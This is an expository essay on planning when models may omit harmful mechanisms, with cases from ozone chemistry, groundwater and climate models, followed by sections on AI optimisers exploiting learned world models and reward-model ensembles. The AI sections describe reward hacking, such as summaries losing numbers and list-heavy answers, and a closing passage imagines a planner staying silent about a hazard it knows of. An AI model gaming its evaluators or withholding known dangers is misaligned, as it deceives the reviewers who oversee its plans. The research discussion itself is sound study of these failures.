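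A good fit with a higher R0 does not prove that the model's structure was adequate. A higher R0 could compensate for missing infections, just as the slope in the straight-line example compensated for most of a missing curve. The total number of deaths would look right, but the model would attribute some hospital and care-home infections to households, schools or workplaces. It would therefore be a poor guide to whether a government should spend money on protecting care homes or on closing schools.

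The evidence therefore points mainly to settings that were too optimistic, though missing structure may also have contributed. This error did not undermine the advice in Report 9. Edeling and colleagues stress that Report 9 never claimed to predict the death count of the following months. Its main conclusions were that the UK would have to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and a higher R0 would have strengthened both.

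### Five consultants and one groundwater site

Later measurements showed how far off the ozone and Covid-19 predictions were. Groundwater managers often need to act before such measurements exist. Their simulations start from what hydrogeologists call a conceptual model, a picture of which underground layers carry water, how they connect, and where water enters and leaves. This picture largely determines the structure of the simulation.

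In 2000, the County of Copenhagen asked five well-regarded consulting firms which parts of a 175 km² area west of the city were most vulnerable to pollution and needed protection. Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2006) describe the result in *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure error*.

The firms had different ideas about how pollution reaches the groundwater. One used the yearly rise and fall of the water level, assuming that large changes indicate a close connection with the surface. Several used a scoring system that combines factors such as soil type and depth to the water, but they chose different weights and added factors of their own. Others simulated water flow. Their maps of the areas most vulnerable to nitrate, a common pollutant from farming, differed substantially, and the existing field data could not show which map was most reliable.

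If the county had hired only one firm and asked for a thorough parameter sweep, it would have received one map with error margins and no sign that four other competent teams would have drawn it differently. Hiring five firms showed how much the answer depended on the choice of model, though not which answer was right. The county could reasonably start by protecting land that all five maps marked as vulnerable, and drill test wells where the maps disagreed.

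Agreement between the five firms would have been harder to interpret, because models can all give the same wrong result. The gas-phase ozone models, for example, all wrongly predicted that ozone loss over Antarctica would not be exceptional.

Refsgaard and his co-authors recommend building several conceptual models, judging how well founded each one is, and then considering how well the whole set represents the plausible possibilities. The last step is the hardest because it requires a judgement about models that no one has built.

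### How often new data overturn a groundwater model

In *The conceptualization model problem—surprise* (2005), the American hydrogeologist John Bredehoeft defined a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model of a site, rather than only changing a parameter. From what he called limited empirical data, he concluded that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses.

If a water company relied on four unrelated models, each with a 20–30% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would be between 59% and 76%. A 20–30% chance would also give the town with the reservoir good reason to drill into the valley wall before raising the dam.

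However, the figure does not measure how often failures cause harm, because a new conceptual model may lead to the same decision as the old one, for example if water reaches a well by an unexpected route but remains clean. The count can also miss errors, because someone has to collect the data that reveal them. A site may produce no surprises simply because it has few test wells.

It is also uncertain how well the figure applies to other groundwater models, since Bredehoeft did not choose his cases at random. The 20–30% figure is too high if experts are more likely to remember or discuss projects that went wrong, and too low if many errors remain undiscovered. The data do not show which bias is larger.

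Bredehoeft advised hydrogeologists to collect as much data as is feasible, by several different methods, and to stay open to a dramatic change in the conceptual model. Different methods help because each can reveal features the others miss. He did not conclude that hydrogeologists should stop using models.

### Why case histories do not give a failure rate

Histories of individual failures are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because people investigate and write about a model that failed to predict a disaster, but seldom about one that left something out and still led to good advice. The table shows two invented worlds in which people would write the same histories.

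| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Models that missed a harmful mechanism | 20 | 200 |
| Failures that someone wrote about | 10 | 10 |
| Successes that someone wrote about | 2 | 2 |

In both worlds, a reader finds twelve histories, ten of which describe failures. The real failure rate is 2% in the first world and 20% in the second, but the reader can't tell from the histories which world they are in. Collecting more histories would not help without knowing how many models there were in total and how likely successes and failures each were to be written about.

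This selection bias also affects what people remember about a single model. The gas-phase models are known for missing the ozone hole, but they also had an important success. In 1974, the chemist Paul Crutzen predicted that chlorine would cause its greatest percentage loss of ozone near 40 km. Solomon reports that later measurements found a loss of about 10% there, as predicted. The models' chemistry was adequate at that height but badly incomplete 20 km lower, where the hole formed.

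Hindsight also makes Noxon's cliff and the surface reactions look like obvious warnings, because we now know which mechanism was real. Scientists in the early 1980s had to consider them alongside many other unexplained measurements and speculative reactions. To find out how useful such warnings are, researchers would have to count the false alarms too.

A systematic study could avoid much of this bias. Researchers would list all the models used for one type of decision before the outcomes were known, follow every model, and record successes and failures by the same rules. The 2013 comparison of nine climate ensembles came closer to this than a collection of famous failures, because the team applied the same tests to every ensemble and reported which ones passed. But it tested how well the ensembles matched known climate, not whether decisions based on them turned out well.

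Even a complete count of failures would depend on when the researchers stopped counting, because omitting a dormant mechanism does not show up as a failure until the mechanism starts and someone notices. In 1976, a reviewer would probably have recorded the gas-phase ozone models as a success over Antarctica, because the spring losses had barely begun.

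## Planning studies and decision rules that allow for a wrong model

Analysts rarely know how often models like theirs omit a harmful mechanism, but they still have to choose a plan. Some look for surprises outside the model that would make their preferred plan fail, or compare several models with different structures. Others use a decision rule that allows for all their models being wrong. How much these methods help depends on what the analysts already know about the missing mechanism.

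### A strategy for the twenty-first century

In a 2003 RAND study, Lempert and colleagues asked which steps taken now would best combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the next hundred years. Their simple model has a rich North and a poor South, each with an economy, a population and pollution. They compared strategies by regret, the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result any available strategy would have achieved in that future.

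One early strategy required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as the economy grew. The team had a computer search for futures in which this strategy did badly. In the worst one, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target ruined the region's economy. The team therefore tried Safety Valve, a strategy under which governments relax the target whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP.

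In Safety Valve's own worst case, people in the South turn out to be highly sensitive to pollution, the region's later governments care nothing about their health, and waves of epidemics follow. The model had no public health or education policies, so the team could not look for a remedy there. But the search did draw their attention to a questionable part of the model, the behaviour of future governments. They suggest that participants in a real exercise might rewrite that part.

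To judge how much such failures mattered, they drew 5,000 futures and kept the 2,278 with plausible populations. Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of them. A strategy with looser targets but no escape clause did better on average in those 51 futures and worse in the rest. It would be the better choice overall only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%.

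### Three surprises from a panel

All these futures came from one model structure. The team therefore turned to a group of RAND experts from various fields, who had spent several months getting to know the model. They presented the argument for Safety Valve and challenged the group to suggest surprises that would defeat it. The experts came up with three, which the team wrote into the model:

- **Technology:** from 2030, pollution per unit of output falls twice as fast without any help from policy.
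- **Population:** a global epidemic doubles death rates between 2030 and 2050.
- **Values:** future generations live in a virtual world and care about nothing familiar to us. The team represented this by changing the preferences of decision-makers from 2030.

Safety Valve performed well under all three surprises. The technology surprise reduced its relative performance the most, because faster technical progress makes early action less necessary. The team then let the technology surprise occur in any year from 2002 to 2100 and drew a new sample, in which Safety Valve had high regret in 61 of 2,264 futures. Switching to a rival strategy would be justified if each of these 61 futures were only five times as likely as each of the others, a combined probability of about 12% instead of 19%.

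Lempert and colleagues describe the three surprises as changes to the model's structure. The surprises do alter relationships that the original ensemble held constant, but each acts through something the model already contained: the rate at which pollution falls, the death rate or the preferences of governments. They also occur whichever strategy the world has chosen, so none of them tests Safety Valve for a harm that the strategy itself would cause. In the reservoir example, by contrast, the gypsum dissolves only because the town raises the water level.

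Comparing strategies by regret can also hide harm. If an epidemic is equally terrible under every strategy, it adds nothing to the regret of any of them.

### Whether a written surprise tests the unknown

Once somebody has written a surprise into a model, it is no longer an unknown unknown to the people who run it. Lempert and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but they hope that a large and varied ensemble will include a future close enough to the real one for planning, even if the real one is a surprise. They also concede that with more time, a better process or more extensive changes to the model, their experts would "undoubtedly" have found surprises that cast doubt on Safety Valve.

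Still, a panel that fails to break a plan provides evidence that more runs can't. Suppose the town's engineers, who put the chance of dangerous gypsum at 2%, consult some geologists. The geologists have an even chance of thinking of gypsum if it is there, and won't mention it if it isn't. If they don't mention it, the engineers should lower their estimate from 2%, where the 10,000 clean runs left it, to about 1%. A panel's silence is stronger evidence the more likely its members were to think of the mechanism, and the RAND team's concession suggests that this chance was not high for their panel.

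Pruyt (2015), in *From Modelling Uncertain Surprises to Simulating Black Swans*, is far more optimistic and concludes that even "total ignorance" can be explored through simulation. He argues that analysts may not need to know exactly what causes a surprise to simulate its effects. His model of vaccine development, which uses fictitious numbers, includes "lucky strikes", or unexpected discoveries. He acknowledges that the number of combinations grows very rapidly when many possible surprises are added, and proposes sampling methods that concentrate on the most interesting ones.

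Pruyt also reports a forecast of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Adding more uncertainty and surprises, such as single funerals that led to dozens of infections, narrowed the predicted range from 18,000–95,000 cases to 18,000–50,000. He calls these surprises "known", so the example shows the value of modelling known events but does not test whether analysts can simulate events that no one has thought of.

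His argument about causes has some force. The town's engineers could add a sudden loss of water with no stated cause, and it would stand in for the gypsum channel even if they had never heard of gypsum. But they would have to choose the size of the loss, and any reservoir runs dry if the loss is large enough. If they apply the same loss to the present dam and the raised one, they learn how much each can withstand, but not that raising the dam makes the loss more likely. A loss of water also can't stand in for a different kind of harm, such as a landslide into the lake.

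### Four models of radicalisation

Analysts can also build several structurally different models of the same problem. *To Radicalize or to Deradicalize?* (Pruyt and Kwakkel, 2011) does this for political radicalisation.

In the first model, a social problem slowly worsens, and a small group of citizens becomes convinced that it is serious. They are frustrated because few people agree with them and little changes. Frustration leads to radical action, which reduces their contact with the rest of society. If they persuade enough people, society tackles the problem and the frustration fades. Otherwise they become more isolated and more radical.

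A sweep of 1,000 runs produced both outcomes, and Pruyt and Kwakkel used a classification algorithm to find which conditions led to each. For example, 269 runs had a particularly low threshold for counting the problem as serious, and all of them ended in radicalisation. Pruyt and Kwakkel warn against reading this share as a 27% probability, since it reflects the ranges they chose.

The model implies that governments should integrate radical groups instead of isolating them. Pruyt and Kwakkel point out that this advice follows from the model's assumption that isolation leads to radicalisation. The sweep varied how many contacts the convinced citizens normally have, but radical action cut those contacts in every run.

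Their second model distinguishes activists, extremists and terrorists. They also made a variant of each model in which convinced citizens can change their minds again. They ran each of the four versions 250 times with different values for twelve parameters and starting conditions, then did a larger experiment with 16,384 runs in total. The versions gave bad results under different conditions. Compared with the others, the first did worst when society could change only slowly, and the second when convinced citizens had few contacts. The two variants did worst when convinced citizens had many contacts.

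Pruyt and Kwakkel compared the four versions but tested no policies in them, so the study does not show whether the best policy depends on the model. They describe the models as toy cases that are too similar to each other, and say a real study would need much more variety. Their follow-up article, *Radicalization under deep uncertainty* (2014), used three models to design policies that adapt to events. Its abstract attributes some counter-intuitive findings to the use of several models, but does not mention a policy that was best in one model and worse in another.

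Related work leaves the same question open. *Analysing the Uncertain Future of Copper with Three Exploratory System Dynamics Models* models three views of copper supply and demand and finds crisis-like behaviour in the copper price. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues do compare policies, testing three ways of setting the Dutch retirement age. A retirement age that follows life expectancy did best across the ensemble, but all the runs came from one model, and none of the three policies kept health costs sustainable.

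Priorities changed in the flood-defence study from the Leeds review, but that study varied the form of one relationship within one model. A single case can't show how often a different model structure would change the preferred plan.

Running rival structures side by side is also harder than running one large sweep. In *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt used two copper models that share only some of their uncertain factors. When models differ in this way, analysts can't simply run both on one set of parameter values, which complicates the experiment and the analysis of the results.

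### Choosing by minimax regret

If credible models disagree about which plan is best, analysts need a rule for choosing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects to the common practice of picking one theory that fits the data and ignoring the rest. He knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler theories, which many scientists prefer, are more likely to be true. He recommends finding the range of results that the data and credible assumptions allow, which economists call partial identification, and then choosing a policy that is reasonable given that range.

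Suppose a county tests 90 of its 100 wells and finds that 60 are clean. The total number of clean wells must be between 60 and 70, because only ten are untested. This is true whatever causes the pollution, even if nobody has thought of that cause. But an untried plan has no such data. Without further assumptions, its possible outcomes range from no harm to total loss, which doesn't help anyone choose.

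Analysts who have a list of credible models can choose a plan by minimax regret. They calculate each plan's regret under each model, then choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives invented losses for two plans.

| | Loss under model 1 | Loss under model 2 | Largest regret with models 1 and 2 | Loss under omitted model 3 | Largest regret with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
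| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Plan B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 40 | 37 |

Under model 1, plan B is better and A has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5. Under model 2, A is better and B has a regret of 6 − 2 = 4. Analysts who have only these two models therefore choose B. If they had included model 3, B would have had a regret of 40 − 3 = 37, and they would have chosen A.

The analysts could not have seen the problem from the first two columns, because the same numbers are compatible with a third model in which A loses 40 and B loses 3, which would have strengthened the case for B. Two other familiar rules also favor B, which has the lower average loss under models 1 and 2 (5.5 against 6) and the lower worst loss (6 against 10). Yet if the analysts had given the omitted model a probability of only 1.4% and split the rest equally between the other two, A would have had the lower expected loss.

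Minimax regret also has a known weakness even when the list of models is complete. Suppose someone proposes a plan C, which loses 30 under model 1 and nothing under model 2. Its regret under model 1 is 25, so the analysts won't choose it. But adding it raises B's regret under model 2 from 4 to 6, while A's largest regret stays at 5, so the preferred plan changes from B to A. Whoever draws up the list of plans can therefore influence the choice by adding a plan that won't be chosen.

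The choice of models matters at least as much. The rule does not use probabilities, so a single far-fetched model with an enormous loss can decide the result. Analysts have to judge which models are credible before they apply the rule, and they can't include a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

### A penalty for distance from the listed models

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for decision-makers who suspect that none of their models is correct, a problem economists call misspecification. The decision-makers start with a list of models that have some scientific basis, such as climate models, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible events. They also consider every other way of assigning probabilities to those events, including those with no scientific basis, but penalize each one more the further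 it is from the nearest listed model.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state the rule in terms of utility. Expressed as losses, each plan receives a score:

score = the highest value of (expected loss − penalty)

Each plan's score is the highest value found across all assignments of probability, and the decision-maker chooses the plan with the lowest score. Listed models carry no penalty. Someone who greatly fears that these models are wrong sets the penalties on other assignments low, so that distant alternatives count for more. If those penalties are infinite, only the listed models count, and the decision-maker compares the plans by their worst expected loss under those models.

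One way to measure the distance is relative entropy. For each event, let q be its probability under the listed model and p its probability under the alternative. The distance is the sum over all events of

p × ln(p / q)

The penalty is this sum multiplied by a positive number λ, which is smaller for a more fearful decision-maker.

Suppose that plan A always loses 6. According to the only listed model, plan B has a 99% chance of losing 4 and a 1% chance of losing 40. Its expected loss is about 4.4, so B looks better. With λ set to 10, the most damaging alternative raises the chance of the large loss from 1% to 27%. B's expected loss becomes 13.7, and subtracting the penalty of 6.7 gives a score of 7.0. Plan A still scores 6, so the cautious decision-maker chooses A.

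Now suppose that the listed model rules out the large loss. Then q is 0, and any alternative in which p is above 0 has an infinite penalty and can never set the score. B therefore scores 4 and wins, however small λ is and however much the decision-maker fears a wrong model. If q were instead one in a million and λ were 2, B would score 12.4 and lose to A.

With several listed models, the same thing happens to any event that all of them rule out. This does not depend on using relative entropy, because one of the axioms behind the rule requires the decision-maker to be indifferent between two plans if they are certain to have the same result under every listed model. Two plans that differ only in an event that every listed model rules out must therefore count as equally good.

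Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping this axiom allows other measures of distance, which can assign a finite penalty to events that the listed models rule out. But the decision-maker would then have to choose that penalty and state how much each plan would lose if the event occurred. For the reservoir, somebody would have to list "the lake drains through the valley wall" as a possible event, which they can do only if they have already thought of the danger.

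Another version of the rule, which measures distance differently, is easier to apply to a stress test. In simple cases, it adds a penalty to each plan's expected loss in proportion to the variance of its losses, so a plan with uneven results scores worse than a steady one with the same average. The town with the raised dam has no months of shortage in any of its 10,000 runs. Its losses have no variance, so the engineers add no penalty, and the plan that depends on the missing gypsum gets a perfect score.

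Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove a result about tests that a plan either passes or fails. Suppose every listed model gives plan B at least as good a chance of passing as plan A. For a broad class of distance measures, including relative entropy, a decision-maker who follows the rule will then never strictly prefer A, however strongly they fear a wrong model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider this a mild form of distrust, because the decision-maker still follows the models when they all agree. Doing so is reasonable if the models have independent errors, but not if they all omit the same mechanism, as the gas-phase ozone models did.

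The rule is most useful when the models include the harmful event but may underestimate its probability, as with the 1% chance of losing 40. A reviewer could extend this protection by giving every plan a small chance of disaster from an unspecified cause, but if the chance and the loss are the same for every plan, this doesn't show which plan would trigger the missing mechanism.

### Reserving probability for something else

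Manski quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote that many hypotheses might explain the known facts equally well although our minds are "unfitted to conceive" them. A decision-maker can acknowledge this by reserving some probability for "something else", a catch-all for every possibility outside the listed models. But "something else" yields no predictions, so the decision-maker can't test it against data or work out what each plan would lose under it.

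Reserving some probability for an unlisted case can still change the question a reviewer asks. Suppose the reviewer reserves 10% for that case and divides the other 90% equally between models 1 and 2 from the table of losses. Plan A then has the lower expected loss if B's loss would exceed A's by more than 4.5 in the unlisted case. No one can calculate that difference, but a reviewer may have good reason to think it is large. For example, if plan B floods a valley and plan A repairs leaking pipes, B changes more things that nobody has studied and is much harder to undo.

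The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss this kind of reasoning in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People cannot list the possibilities they are unaware of, but they can learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to be unaware of something important. Groundwater specialists could learn this from Bredehoeft's count of surprises at groundwater sites, and could base a rough first guess of how much probability to reserve on it.

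Decision-makers also need a way to revise their probabilities when someone thinks of a new possibility. A simple proposal is to reduce all the old probabilities in the same proportion. If models 1 and 2 each had 50% and the new model gets 10%, the old ones would each drop to 45%. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this.

For example, the reservoir's gauge shows a much greater loss of water than evaporation can explain, so the engineers think the gauge is three times as likely to be faulty as sound. Then a colleague mentions that the bed of a reservoir can leak. A leak could explain the reading even if the gauge is sound, so the odds should shift towards a sound gauge, although the engineers have taken no new measurements.

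### What the reviewer has to know already

The methods differ in how precisely the reviewer must be able to describe the danger.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises from a panel | Experts who might think of the mechanism, and a way to write it into the model | Mechanisms that nobody on the panel suggests |
| Several model structures | Two or more credible accounts of how the system works | Harms that every model omits |
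| Minimax regret | Each plan's loss under each credible model | Harms that appear only in an omitted model |
| Penalty for distance | A list of possible events, probabilities for them, and a choice of λ | Events that all the listed models rule out |
| Probability for something else | A rough idea of how often similar models fail, and of which plans leave more room for surprises | The identity of the harm, and what to do about it |

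Reserving probability for "something else" requires the least knowledge from the reviewer, who can prefer a plan that the town can undo without knowing anything about gypsum. But most large or unfamiliar projects leave room for surprises, and many of them are worth building, so a reviewer who always chose the more familiar plan would reject good dams along with bad ones. To distinguish good dams from bad ones, the reviewer needs something much more specific, such as a reason to drill into the valley wall. That would have to come from a person or a planner with knowledge of the valley that the model lacks.

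## Experiments with AI systems that optimise against learned models

An AI planner often searches for the plan that scores highest in a model, and this search tends to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong. A common defence is to train several models and distrust any plan on which they disagree. Researchers test this defence by training the models on the same data, letting an optimiser search for whatever has the highest average or minimum score across them, and then measuring how good the result really is. So far, ensembles have caught many errors that only some models make, but not the errors that all of them share.

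### Simulated robots

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) describe an early test on six simulated robots, from a swimmer to a humanoid. For each robot, they trained a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's position and speed will change after a given movement. An algorithm then improved the robot's policy, the program that controls it, by trying it out in the learned model. A full physics simulator took the place of the real world.

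With a single dynamics model, the swimmer's predicted score rose while its real score fell. The algorithm had pushed the policy towards movements for which there was little data, where the model's errors could raise the predicted score.

Kurutach and colleagues then trained up to 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. At each simulated step, a randomly chosen model predicted what would happen next. Five models gave better results than one, and adding more improved the results further. The method used about a hundredth of the data needed by standard methods that learn directly in the physics simulator, and performed as well. But when the team used the mean or median of the models' predictions instead of one chosen at random, the policy for one robot, the half-cheetah, still got worse late in training.

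Besides using an ensemble, the team ran the new policy in the physics simulator for at least 3,000 steps after each round and retrained every model on the results. If the policy had exploited an error that all the models shared, the new data would have exposed it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an ensemble works without such trials. The town with the reservoir can't run them, because it can't flood its valley wall as a test.

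### Reward models from different pretraining runs

A reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the outputs of a language model. Developers use the scores to select better answers or to train the language model to produce them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether bad answers are less likely to get high scores from an ensemble of reward models than from a single one.

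They pretrained five language models with different random seeds. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on data for one task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. A five-member ensemble could contain models from five pretraining runs or five fine-tuned versions of one run.

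On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more when used to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, but two from different runs did so only 26% of the time.

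Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model. The table shows how often this larger model preferred the selected output to one from the same language model without any selection. The ensembles here average their members' scores.

| Reward model used to select | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Assistant's answers, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
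| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuned versions of one run | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining runs | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better in every comparison than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For summaries by the largest models, an ensemble of fine-tuned versions gained 2 percentage points over a single model, and separate pretraining added another 2.7. Selecting by the ensemble's lowest score instead of its average made little difference.

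Eisenstein and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model to raise its score and is a much stronger form of optimisation than picking from 64 candidates. In some runs, the score from the reward models used in training kept rising while the score from the larger reward model fell. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs.

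Even with separate pretraining runs, some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them:

- **Assistant's answers:** the share written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%.
- **Summaries of Reddit posts:** they became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original.
- **Summaries trained for factual accuracy:** they became shorter and left out numbers.

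Eisenstein and colleagues think that optimisation moves the outputs far from the training data, into areas where all the reward models are wrong in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same reason for doubting ensembles.

The larger reward model used to measure quality learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors. A second automated judge, not trained on that data, scored the outputs as worse after further training in more cases. The experiment is good evidence that diversity helps, but without human ratings it can't show exactly how much.

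### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

If five judges each give an answer 8 points out of 10, the answer might deserve 8, or it might deserve 3 and all five judges might have overrated it by 5. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges in general. As with a discrepancy term, separating an answer's quality from the judges' shared error requires outside information.

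They also derive a limit on how much a search can inflate the winning score. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the panel will on average overrate the winner by at most

s × √(2 ln K)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error in the panel's average score. The formula assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and it leaves out any error that is the same for all the candidates.

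Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. With five judges and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.0 points. Using an unlimited number of such judges would lower it only to 1.9, while searching a million candidates with five judges would raise it to 4.1.

In a test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 under the formula used earlier for related climate models. But they measured errors against another learned judge, and any random noise in that reference judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel. The four judges may therefore have been more independent than this figure suggests.

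An especially useful experiment used school maths problems with known answers, so the judges' scores could be checked. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. Of the 120 problems kept for the final test, about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The answer with the highest average score was correct in 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for the answer a typical single judge scored highest. The ensemble helped, but in most problems with a correct answer available, it still gave a wrong one the highest average score.

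Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the figures may not apply to better models. The experiment also doesn't show whether judges from different model families would share fewer errors.

### Disagreement as a warning of danger

Robot planners often use a world model, a learned model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. A standard safety measure is to train several world models and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. Wang (2026) tested this in *Learning from World Feedback* with a simulated robot that had to cross a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles.

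The robot collided in 26% of trials without a penalty for disagreement, 30% with a small penalty and 34% with a larger one. With 200 trials per setting, the rise of eight percentage points could be partly due to chance, but the penalty clearly did not make the robot much safer.

By contrast, a penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser sensor, reduced collisions to 1%. A small network trained on past collisions reduced them to 14%.

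Wang explains that models disagree where the robot's movement is hard to predict, while collisions happen close to obstacles, and these are mostly different places. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable routes, some of which ran close to obstacles. He limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything and where outcomes worsen suddenly, as in a collision.

Other researchers have had more success with disagreement between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a method that measures uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, and reports that it works on real robots trained only on recorded data. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), a model's errors outside its training data typically correlate strongly with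 its estimated uncertainty, although poor uncertainty estimates often harm performance.

Distance from the training data may explain part of the difference. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement indicated the worst predictions only in situations close to the training data. If this holds more widely, disagreement is least useful as a warning for unfamiliar plans, where a warning is most needed.

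Vakalis also compared five sizes of one world model. The largest model predicted rewards almost as well as the best of the five, but it was the worst at predicting how actions change the robot's movement, and plans made with it did very badly. Checking only the reward predictions would have missed the problem.

### False benefits and omitted harms

Most of these experiments measure false benefits, which are gains that exist only in the model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports an example in which a humanoid robot had to grab a box. In the world model, the box sometimes jumped into the robot's hand or slid towards it as if pulled by an invisible force. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot and retrained the model on the recorded data, which removed both errors. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows a world model predicting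 success for a sequence of robot movements that fails in reality.

A single trial can show that a predicted benefit fails to appear, but it may miss a harm that the model omits, because the plan can still deliver every predicted benefit. The raised dam would supply more water for years while the gypsum dissolved, so an early trial would look like a success.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. Either a false benefit or an omitted harm in the model can cause this error. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. It also derives a "safe horizon" within which planners can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

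Experiments can detect an omitted harm only if the researchers measure something that the model's score leaves out. Kurutach and colleagues scored the half-cheetah on its speed and effort. A fast, low-effort gait that would wear out a real robot's joints would therefore have scored well in both the learned models and the physics simulator.

The summaries that lost their numbers are a closer example of an omitted harm. The reward models scored how well a summary agreed with its source but not how informative it was. A short, vague summary contains little that could be wrong, so removing useful information was an easy way for the optimiser to raise its score. Harm was not the optimiser's objective, but no model in the ensemble measured the lost information.

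*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest example in these studies, a car tested in the driving simulator CARLA. The car's planner chose between actions by predicting up to 15 steps ahead with a world model. When the researchers gave the car the positions of obstacles and special rules for avoiding them, it avoided all 28 obstacles. Without this help, in three runs of a route with three obstacles, it avoided none and completed on average only 44% of the route.

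The team then looked for the point at which the model's predictions lost information about the obstacles. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the model's internal state. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier correctly identified which was which 85% of the time while the model was receiving camera images, but only 71% of the time after 15 imagined steps. The car was therefore planning with predictions that were losing information about the obstacle.

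The planner also had five prediction networks whose disagreement was supposed to indicate uncertainty. Disagreement identified the scene with the obstacle only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. All five networks lost the obstacle in the same way.

The study has several weaknesses. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, and its five networks shared most of their structure, so they were less independent than five separate models. They trained the classifier on states based on camera images, which may partly explain why it performed worse on imagined states. Unlike the gypsum, the obstacle was also visible before the model lost track of it.

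*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven robot world models and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduce the ways robots fail. But its researchers, like Wang, knew which failures to look for. None of these studies tests an ensemble on a harm that its designers had not thought of.

### How far the climate comparison carries over

Multi-model climate ensembles and ensembles of separately pretrained reward models both suggest that an ensemble covers more possibilities when its members differ more deeply. The reward models differed in what they had learned, but they all had the same design and learned from samples of the same text. Climate models from different centres usually differ in their equations too, so the AI result is weaker evidence about structural diversity.

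The larger difference is that an optimiser, unlike the real climate, tends to find errors in the models, because it searches for high scores and some errors raise them. Suppose that all the members of an ensemble greatly overrate one plan in a thousand. A reviewer who checks a single random plan has a 0.1% chance of meeting the error. An optimiser that compares 3,000 random plans has about a 95% chance of finding at least one overrated plan, and will probably choose it. Extra runs therefore make the optimiser more likely to find the error, although by the same calculation they help a reviewer find failures in a stress test.

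Good average coverage is therefore less reassuring when an optimiser has chosen the plan. A reviewer can partly correct for this by checking the plan with models the optimiser could not use. In an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Some of the inflation was detectable with models from other runs because they did not share all of the first model's errors, but errors common to every run would remain hidden.

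## Whether reviewers can learn of mechanisms that only the planner understands

A planner with a superhuman grasp of geology could give the town's engineers a reason to drill into the valley wall, but they may never hear it. The planner may not know about the gypsum either, and may propose the higher dam simply because it stores more water. It may know about the gypsum and be ready to say so, but have been asked only for a plan that prevents shortages. Or it may keep silent about what it knows, or be unable to explain it in terms the engineers understand.

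The simulation gives the same output in all three cases because its inputs are the plan and the parameter values, not what the planner knows. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the simulation to tell these cases apart, or to find the gypsum when the planner doesn't know about it either.

### Removing one step at a time

The planner's knowledge can change which plan it proposes, but not how the simulation scores a given plan. A reviewer could look for traces of that knowledge by removing each step in turn and rerunning the simulation. The case for this test is inferred from how planners choose steps, not from experiments.

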